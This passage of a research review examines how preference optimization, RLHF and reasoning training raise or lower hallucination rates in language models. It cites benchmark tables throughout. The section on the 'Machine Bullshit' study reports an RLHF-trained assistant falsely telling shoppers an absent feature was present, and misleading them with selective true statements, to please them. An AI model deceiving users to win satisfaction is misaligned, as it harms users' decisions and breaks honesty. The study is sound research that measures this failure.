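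This also suggests why increasing λ eventually stops helping. Chaduvula and colleagues tried nine values of λ from 0 to 100. Even small values improved factuality, λ = 20 clearly beat standard DPO, and results between 50 and 100 were similar. The next table shows hallucination rates on held-out prompts, measured as the share of answers that GPT-4o-mini scored below 5 out of 10 for factuality.

| Model | Before | Standard DPO | Flipped labels, λ = 0 | Flipped labels, λ = 100 |
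|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.2% | 8.0% | 3.6% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4% | 30.2% | 28.0% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2-7B | 18.2% | 23.8% | 17.6% | 8.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 25.8% | 29.0% | 26.0% | 15.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.2% | 9.2% | 6.4% | 6.8% |

Standard DPO raised the hallucination rate in four of these five models. The margin helped all of them except Gemma-2-9B, for which flipping the labels alone was enough. For the smaller Gemma-2-2B, F-DPO's rate of 11.6% was lower than standard DPO's 14.2% but higher than the original model's 9.8%. Helpfulness scores on the same prompts rose in all seven trained models.

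Some of this improvement reflects qualities other than truth. The labelling instructions required GPT-4o-mini to mark an answer as hallucinated if it was vague or left out critical facts, so the labels combined truth with completeness. The judge also gave low factuality scores to answers that complied with unethical requests and high scores to refusals. Because GPT-4o-mini both labelled the training data and graded the results, F-DPO may have optimized for that model's particular biases.

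Results on other prompts were less impressive. On AlpacaEval's general instructions, Qwen2.5-14B's hallucination rate fell from 0.9% to 0.8% after training, while Qwen3-8B's rose from 1.7% to 3.0%. These low starting rates left little room to improve. On TruthfulQA, Qwen2.5-14B's MC1 score rose from 50.0% to 58.5%, while standard DPO lowered it to 47.2%.

### Adding new facts with less forgetting

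Filtering out unfamiliar facts is no help to a developer who wants the model to learn them. Kaplan and colleagues tried self-distillation, which adds a penalty for moving away from an earlier copy of the model:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} + \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{copy}} \,\|\, \pi\big)$$

The copy had trained for one pass on known facts, so it had learned the question format but no new facts. Here, λ was 1. The penalty resembles the KL penalty in RLHF, but it compares the models' predictions on the training answers instead of on newly generated ones.

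When the training data contained equal numbers of known and unknown facts, ordinary SFT lowered accuracy on other known facts by about 15 points from its peak. With self-distillation, accuracy fell by only about 2 points, and the model learned nearly as many of the new facts. Training only the attention layers also protected old facts, but the model learned just 1% of the new ones.

The benefit also appeared when training on 15,000 ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset. Accuracy on known facts ended 7.4 points below its peak with SFT and 1.7 points below with self-distillation. Self-distillation also scored slightly higher on AlpacaEval (52.3% against 50.5%). The factual test still used short questions with a single right answer, so it does not measure how many false claims the model would make in a long answer.

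The order of the examples can help too. Dang and colleagues trained a model on unknown facts and put a batch of known ones at the end. When the known facts made up 20% of the data, accuracy came close to that of a model trained only on known facts. Mixing the same known facts in at random worked less well.

Another option is to give the model more material about each new fact. *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading* (2025) trains the model on synthetic study texts generated from a set of documents. This raised recall on questions about company finances by 16 percentage points over ordinary fine-tuning. Better recall of new material does not show that the model kept its older knowledge.

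Most of these experiments used models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, and the largest, Llama 2 70B, dates from 2023. Larger models should be less affected if Kaplan and colleagues' account is right, because it predicts that forgetting declines as a model's internal vectors get longer and as its confidence in the old fact grows. The same training set will also contain fewer unfamiliar facts for a model that has already learned more. But the team tested no model above 8 billion parameters, and developers tend to train stronger models on harder material, which may be just as unfamiliar.

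## Hallucination rates before and after reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can lower a model's hallucination rate on one measure and raise it on another. The measured change also depends on the baseline, which may be the pretrained model, the model after SFT or a separate product from the same developer.

### InstructGPT

OpenAI measured hallucination in InstructGPT on "closed-domain" tasks, such as summarizing a supplied text, where an answer should add nothing from outside the prompt. Contractors marked whether each answer contained made-up information. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports made-up information in 21% of InstructGPT's answers and 41% of GPT-3's.

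GPT-3 had received no fine-tuning, so that comparison combines the effects of SFT and reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) announced the same model, and the accompanying results include the intermediate SFT model.

| Model | Closed-domain answers with made-up information | TruthfulQA score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 41.4% | 0.224 |
| After SFT | 7.8% | 0.206 |
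| InstructGPT (after SFT and RLHF) | 17.2% | 0.413 |

SFT removed most of the closed-domain hallucination, and reinforcement learning then more than doubled what remained. InstructGPT's advantage over GPT-3 on these tasks therefore comes from SFT. The 17.2% rate is lower than the paper's 21%, possibly because the paper's figure pools models of several sizes.

The training data may explain why reinforcement learning had this effect. OpenAI told raters to put helpfulness first when they compared answers for training, and to put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluation. Summarization and questions about a supplied text made up less than 7% of the reward model's prompts, while 46% were for open-ended generation, such as writing a story, where invention is often welcome. The reward model was therefore probably trained on few comparisons in which raters ranked an answer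 lower for adding to its source.

On TruthfulQA, supervised fine-tuning slightly lowered the score and reinforcement learning doubled it. Raters may find a popular misconception easier to recognize than an extra detail in a summary, which they can catch only by rereading the source. When the prompt told the model to answer "I have no comment" if unsure, InstructGPT tended to give true but uninformative answers, while GPT-3 more often gave false ones.

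### A reward learned from corrected answers

Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The Dawn After the Dark*, used reinforcement learning specifically to reduce hallucination. They started with Alpaca 7B and Vicuna 7B, which had already learned to follow instructions by imitation. GPT-4 listed the false statements in a model's answer, then rewrote the answer until it found none, up to a limit of five rewrites. They trained a reward model to prefer the rewritten answer to the original, then used PPO to train the language model against it. The paper calls this RLHF, although the preferences came from GPT-4's corrections.

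The test had 1,000 questions, about 200 from each of five fields. The team kept only questions on which ChatGPT's answers varied. GPT-4 extracted the factual statements from each answer and judged them from its own knowledge. Only statements it labeled false counted as errors, and its labels matched human labels 91.5–94.7% of the time, depending on the field. Each cell in the table shows the hallucination rate before and after reinforcement learning.

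| Field | Alpaca: false statements | Alpaca: answers with an error | Vicuna: false statements | Vicuna: answers with an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedicine | 30.9% → 28.3% | 75.6% → 67.0% | 27.8% → 25.9% | 72.6% → 70.9% |
| Finance | 29.0% → 28.7% | 73.4% → 70.1% | 25.3% → 23.9% | 73.1% → 70.3% |
| Science | 13.2% → 13.8% | 48.0% → 47.0% | 13.8% → 13.5% | 49.5% → 48.5% |
| Education | 28.9% → 26.3% | 78.8% → 64.0% | 27.6% → 25.4% | 70.8% → 68.3% |
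| General knowledge | 29.0% → 25.0% | 65.3% → 55.3% | 30.3% → 25.8% | 64.5% → 53.8% |

Nineteen of the 20 rates fell, but the average share of false statements dropped by only about two percentage points for each model. The drop was largest in general knowledge and smallest in science. Li and colleagues suggest that RLHF usually neglects specialist fields, but their own training questions included more than 1,000 on science. The science error rate also started low, which left less to correct.

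Alpaca's improvement in education looks much larger when measured by answer than by statement. The share of answers with an error fell by 15 points, while the share of false statements fell by less than 3. According to the team, the trained models wrote more concise answers. If errors were independent, these figures would imply that the average answer shrank from about 4.6 statements to 3.3. Had answers stayed at their original length, the gain in accuracy would have lowered the share with an error by only about 4 points.

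The experiment did not measure coverage, so the shorter answers may have lost useful facts. GPT-4 supplied both the training signal and the final verdicts, so the evaluation would miss any false claims that GPT-4 rates as true.

### Base models and their instruction-tuned versions

*The Hallucinations Leaderboard* (Hong, Gema and colleagues, 2024) compared base models with fine-tuned versions on faithfulness and factuality, each scored as an average over several tests, with higher scores being better. The faithfulness tests include summarization, reading comprehension, following detailed instructions, and passages in which the correct answer had been swapped for another name. The factuality tests include short questions without a supporting document, judgments of true and false statements, and multiple-choice TruthfulQA.

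| Fine-tuned model | Base model | Change in faithfulness | Change in factuality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Llama 2 7B | +0.8 | +2.4 |
| Vicuna 7B v1.5 | Llama 2 7B | −0.8 | +11.3 |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | Llama 2 13B | +2.6 | +0.1 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | Mistral 7B | +4.6 | −4.7 |
| Zephyr 7B | Mistral 7B | −2.5 | −0.3 |
| OpenHermes 2.5 | Mistral 7B | +5.3 | +2.0 |
| Falcon 7B Instruct | Falcon 7B | +0.8 | −2.8 |

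Hong and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning makes models more faithful, while factuality improves slightly or gets worse. This holds as a general tendency, but Vicuna shows the opposite pattern, and Zephyr's scores fell on both measures. The average change in factuality is +1.1 points with Vicuna included and −0.6 without it.

These results are better evidence about instruction tuning than about reinforcement learning. The two Llama 2 Chat models were trained with RLHF and Zephyr with DPO, and those three show no common pattern. The other four learned by imitation. Several of the tests measure hallucination only indirectly. The summarization score measures word overlap with a reference summary, and some question sets require an exact match, so a tuned model can lose points for giving the right answer within a longer reply.

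### Knowing the truth and reporting it

A model can state a falsehood because it lacks the relevant fact or despite having it. The rates above do not separate these cases. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried to separate them by comparing a model's assertions with a measure of its beliefs. The title refers to the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's definition of bullshit as speech produced with indifference to the truth.

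Their main experiment used a simulated shop. A user wanted a product with a particular feature but could see only the prices, while an AI assistant had further information about each product. The researchers split the scenarios equally between those where the cheapest item had the feature, those where it lacked it, and those where this information was missing.

A judge model recorded whether the assistant claimed that the feature was present, absent or uncertain. Separately, the researchers put the same fact to the assistant as a multiple-choice question and used the probability of its first token as its belief, p. With y equal to 1 when the model asserts that a statement is true and 0 when it asserts that it is false, they defined

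$$\text{Bullshit Index} = 1 - |r(p, y)|$$

where r is the correlation between beliefs and claims. Suppose a model gives half of all statements a probability of 0.9 and the other half 0.1. If it asserts only the likely half, the correlation is 1 and the index is 0. If it also asserts half of the unlikely statements, the index rises to 0.42. A model that always asserted the opposite of its belief would score 0 too, because its claims would still depend on what it believed. The sign of r distinguishes that kind of lying from sincerity.

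The team compared models before and after RLHF that rewarded immediate user satisfaction. The table shows what Llama 3 8B claimed about the feature.

| The assistant's information | Claimed present | Claimed uncertain | Claimed absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% → 97.8% | 8.8% → 1.0% | 3.7% → 1.2% |
| Information missing | 20.9% → 84.5% | 62.3% → 9.7% | 16.8% → 5.8% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% → 67.9% | 26.3% → 6.3% | 61.9% → 25.8% |

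Before training, the assistant's information supported 73% of its claims that the feature was present, compared with only 39% after training. RLHF multiplied the odds of such a claim by about 16 when the feature was absent and by about 21 when the information was missing. Under the exponential formula, a reward advantage of roughly 3β for telling users what they hope to hear produces these increases.

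The Bullshit Index rose by 0.285, and the claims followed the assistant's information much less closely. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model became less committed to reporting the truth but not much more confused about it. The multiple-choice question measures belief imperfectly, since a model can answer differently in a test than in conversation. But when the feature was absent, the assistant's instructions contained the correct answer, so poor memory cannot explain the false claims.

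Users gave the top satisfaction rating to more than 80% of the trained model's answers, which the paper describes as a 48% increase. The reward was an extreme case because users could not check the feature and so could not penalize false claims about it. The experiment shows what can happen when truth has almost no effective weight, which is not the case in all RLHF.

RLHF also made the assistant more likely to mislead with true statements. The paper calls this "paltering" and gives the example of praising a fund's strong historical returns while leaving out its high risks. In the shop, paltering increased by 57.8% and unverified claims by 55.6%. In a regression, paltering reduced the quality of users' purchases by 0.49 points before RLHF and 0.89 afterwards, while the harm from unverified claims hardly changed. A paltering answer can have a factual precision of 100%, so detecting it requires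 a measure of coverage that includes the omitted risks.

The increases were smaller in 2,400 scenarios outside the shop, at 8–10% for each kind of misleading language. The labels for misleading language are also less reliable than the claims about product features. People barely agreed on which answers were misleading, with agreement scores between 0.03 and 0.18 on a scale where 1 is perfect. However, the AI judge matched the majority view 70–90% of the time.

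### Reasoning models and their ordinary counterparts

Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer. Developers train them largely with rewards for correct answers in mathematics and programming. Chen and colleagues at Meta tested whether these models are also more accurate when they write long factual answers. The figures are averages across six question sets. An error is a claim that web search results do not support, and the win rate is measured against the ordinary model in the same pair.

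| Model | Factual precision | Supported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 51.4% | 21.9 | – |
| QwQ-32B (reasoning) | 38.3% | 27.3 | 68.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 55.0% | 30.7 | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 44.7% | 27.0 | 55.0% |

Both reasoning models had lower precision on all six sets. QwQ-32B gave more supported claims than Qwen, so part of its loss in precision could be due to longer answers. DeepSeek-R1 had lower precision than DeepSeek-V3 and also gave fewer supported claims. GPT-4o still rated the reasoning models' answers higher, so a developer who relied on win rates would have seen an improvement.

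Chen and colleagues hypothesize that reinforcement learning on mathematics and code neglected factuality. Comparing the paired models cannot test this because they differ in more than one training step. DeepSeek-V3 had its own fine-tuning, including reinforcement learning, and DeepSeek built R1 from the same pretrained base instead of from the finished V3. R1 also learned from examples of readable reasoning before and between its rounds of reinforcement learning. Any of these differences, or the long reasoning itself, could have changed R1's accuracy.

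Reasoning and reinforcement learning do not lower precision by themselves, since the same team used factuality rewards to raise the precision of a model trained to reason. The reward is therefore a more plausible cause of lower precision than the algorithm.

Li and Ng (2025) compared a wider range of models in *The Hallucination Dilemma* and reached a similar conclusion about reasoning models. They tested the models on the written version of TruthfulQA, a Chinese counterpart called HalluQA, and HaluEval-QA, in which a model picks the correct answer from two candidates. The table gives the share of truthful or correct responses.

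| Model | TruthfulQA | HaluEval-QA | HalluQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 53.0% | 70.6% | 59.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 45.2% | 51.8% | 51.1% |
| GPT-4o | 59.0% | 62.6% | 53.1% |
| o1 (reasoning) | 62.4% | 70.2% | 56.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 36.7% | 38.4% | 32.0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 6.9% | 11.6% | 3.1% |

OpenAI's o1 did better than GPT-4o on all three tests, so reasoning training does not always increase hallucination. The largest drop, in the last pair, cannot come directly from reinforcement learning, because DeepSeek trained R1-Distill-Qwen-7B to imitate about 800,000 of R1's outputs. DeepSeek also started it from a version of Qwen specialized in mathematics. Imitating a much larger model may also have exposed it to many unfamiliar facts, which can encourage guessing.

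Its score of 11.6% on HaluEval-QA also looks suspicious. Random guessing between two answers should score about 50%, so the model probably failed to give a usable answer to many questions. Counting those failures as hallucinations would exaggerate the difference between the two models.

### Outcome-only rewards

Li and Ng examined 200 questions that DeepSeek-V3 answered correctly and R1 did not, and traced most of the errors to faulty reasoning steps. They blame rewards that give 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else, and offer three theoretical reasons.

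The first is noisy training. If a model has probability p of answering correctly and each correct answer contributes a gradient of size g, the average gradient is pg and its standard deviation is g√(p(1 − p)). The noise relative to the signal is therefore

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}$$

which is 1 when p is 50% and about 10 when p is 1%. On hard questions, most samples teach the model nothing and an occasional success has a large effect.

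Li and Ng next argue that a model must keep trying varied answers to find a correct one, and that this variety increases hallucinations. Finally, a model that always gives the same wrong answer never receives a reward, so the gradient is zero and training doesn't correct it.

These arguments better explain why outcome-only training can fail to remove errors than why it would add new ones. A model stuck on a wrong answer was already giving that answer. The argument about variety also fits poorly with the common finding that training with answer keys concentrates probability on fewer solutions. The lack of a penalty for guessing is a simpler explanation, and the experiments on the hallucination tax support it directly.

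Another weakness of outcome-only rewards is that a correct answer earns full credit even if the reasoning contains false statements. Li and Ng address this with Factuality-aware Step-wise Policy Optimization (FSPO), which also scores each sentence of the reasoning:

$$R(y) = R_{\text{answer}}(y) + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j$$

The reward is R_answer plus the average of f_j over the N sentences. R_answer is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if not. The score f_j is 1 if the supplied evidence supports sentence j, −1 if the evidence contradicts it and 0 if the sentence is neutral, such as "Wait, let me check." A wrong answer with four supported sentences earns 1, the same as a correct answer with four neutral ones. A correct answer with two supported sentences, one neutral and one contradicted earns 1.25.

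FSPO then adjusts the training signal within each answer. GRPO normally applies one advantage to every token in an answer, so a false sentence in a correct answer becomes more likely along with the rest. FSPO reverses the sign of the advantage for such sentences, so a contradicted sentence in a correct answer with an advantage of 1.2 gets −1.2. It also reverses the sign for supported sentences in wrong answers, so if the answer has an advantage of −0.8, a supported sentence gets +0.8.

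The team trained three models on 8,000 mathematics problems and 2,000 factual questions paired with Wikipedia passages. The table shows the change from the original model.

| Model | TruthfulQA | HaluEval-QA | HalluQA | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B base | 38.2% → 58.4% | 48.0% → 83.0% | 39.5% → 52.0% | 35.7% → 75.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 36.7% → 54.0% | 38.4% → 64.7% | 32.0% → 50.0% | 51.6% → 74.7% |
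| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 26.4% → 41.1% | 36.7% → 67.1% | 12.2% → 42.0% | 33.1% → 68.3% |

A separate comparison gives better evidence about the reward's effect because it kept the starting model and training data the same. FSPO beat GRPO trained on the answer reward alone on HaluEval-QA and MATH-500. It also beat a version that added the sentence scores to the total reward but did not reverse any advantages. FSPO's responses were about as long as those from ordinary GRPO and contained better-supported reasoning, so the gain did not come from writing less.

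The size of the improvement on HaluEval-QA is harder to interpret. The benchmark's questions come from HotpotQA, which also supplied part of the training data, and all three models started below the score for random choice. Some of the gain may reflect familiarity with the question type or better compliance with the format. FSPO also needs evidence for every factual question. Its sentence score does not measure relevance, so a true but irrelevant sentence in a wrong answer receives a positive advantage, much as padding does under a plain precision reward.

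### Commercial models in 2026

The research models above are small or old, and current commercial systems make far fewer factual errors. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) tests these systems on difficult questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. A model's net score is its percentage of correct answers minus its percentage of wrong ones, with no penalty for declining to answer.

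The benchmark defines its hallucination rate as

$$\frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong} + \text{partly right} + \text{not attempted}}$$

This fraction excludes correct answers. It measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give a right one, so it is a poor guide to how often a user will see an error. The share of wrong answers among all questions equals accuracy minus the net score, which gives the following approximate results for three models at their highest effort settings.

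| Model | Correct | Wrong | Partly right or not attempted | Benchmark's hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 9% | 57% |

Artificial Analysis published the GPT-5.5 figures earlier in 2026 and the Fable 5.1 figures before Fable 5.2 came out. In October 2026 the company removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so results from before and after that change are not strictly comparable.

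The newer Claude model's share of wrong answers was half the older model's, and both declined the same share of questions. The share of correct answers therefore rose by as much as the share of wrong answers fell. Better recall is the natural explanation, although the newer model may also have declined different questions.

Gemini 4 Carbon follows a different strategy. At medium effort, its hallucination rate by the benchmark's definition was 4%, so it gave wrong answers to at most 4% of all questions. Its net score was at most 64, the third-place score, so it answered at most about 65% of questions correctly and left about a third or more unanswered. Even at that upper limit, it would beat Fable 5.2 only if the penalty for a wrong answer were at least 1.3 times the credit for a right one.

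A model can also have a low hallucination rate because it has little knowledge and declines to answer nearly every question. In the results from before Fable 5.2, MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, had the lowest rate, 1%. GPT-6 Astra had the highest net score in those results, 44. Its accuracy was at most 65%, the third-highest accuracy, so it answered at most about 21% of the questions wrongly.

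The leading scores have risen quickly. When Artificial Analysis (2025) introduced the benchmark in November 2025, the best models scored just above zero, with barely more right answers than wrong ones. Claude 4.1 Opus led because it hallucinated less often, while OpenAI's and xAI's models owed their scores to higher accuracy.

Caution varies with the test as well as the model. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model answered 70.8% of AA-Omniscience questions correctly. On ECLeKTic, a set of multilingual questions based on Wikipedia articles that existed in only one language, it answered 12.1% wrongly and replied "Unsure" to 55.2%, which leaves about 33% correct. It rejected 80.0% of false premises, compared with 76.0% for Claude Opus 4.6.

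Error rates are much lower on ordinary requests than on questions chosen to be difficult. AIgazine reports OpenAI's results on prompts that resemble real ChatGPT conversations. An AI grader checked the answers against information on the web.

| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with a major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% |

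GPT-5.1 was slightly less accurate than GPT-5 on both measures, so a newer version is not always more accurate. These figures do not include abstention rates or coverage, and they are not comparable with results from AA-Omniscience, which has much harder questions.

None of these results show what reinforcement learning contributed. Artificial Analysis tests only finished products, not versions from earlier training stages. It also lists Fable 5.2 with a "default fallback", apparently another model that takes over some requests, so the tested system may include more than one model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement credits years of work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment together, so outsiders can't tell which of them reduced errors. Artificial Analysis suggested in 2025 that Grok 4 owed its high accuracy to its size and pretraining compute. That would fit the view that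 pretraining supplies most of a model's facts, while fine-tuning has more influence on whether it guesses when it doesn't know something.

### Direction and likely cause

| Source | Comparison | What counts as an error | Direction | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-3 → SFT | Answer adds to its source | Down, 41% to 8% | Imitating human answers |
| OpenAI | SFT → InstructGPT | Answer adds to its source | Up, 8% to 17% | Raters put helpfulness first |
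| Li and colleagues | Two 7B models before and after PPO | False statement | Down about 2 points | Reward for corrected answers |
| Hong and colleagues | Base → fine-tuned | Low scores on faithfulness and factuality tests | Mixed; faithfulness usually better | Practice in following instructions |
| Liang and colleagues | Llama 3 8B before and after RLHF | Claiming a feature that is absent | Up, 12% to 68% | Reward for satisfaction that users could not check against the truth |
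| Chen and colleagues | Ordinary and reasoning models | Unsupported claim | Up 10–13 points | Unclear; rewards that ignore factuality are one candidate |
| Li and Ng | GPT-4o and o1 | Untruthful or incorrect response | Down 3–8 points | Unclear; several training differences |
| Li and Ng | Three models before and after FSPO | Untruthful or incorrect response | Down 13–35 points | Checking each reasoning step, plus practice on similar questions |
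| Artificial Analysis | Claude Fable 5.1 and 5.2 | Wrong answer, out of all questions | Down, 24% to 12% | Probably better recall; training step unclear |
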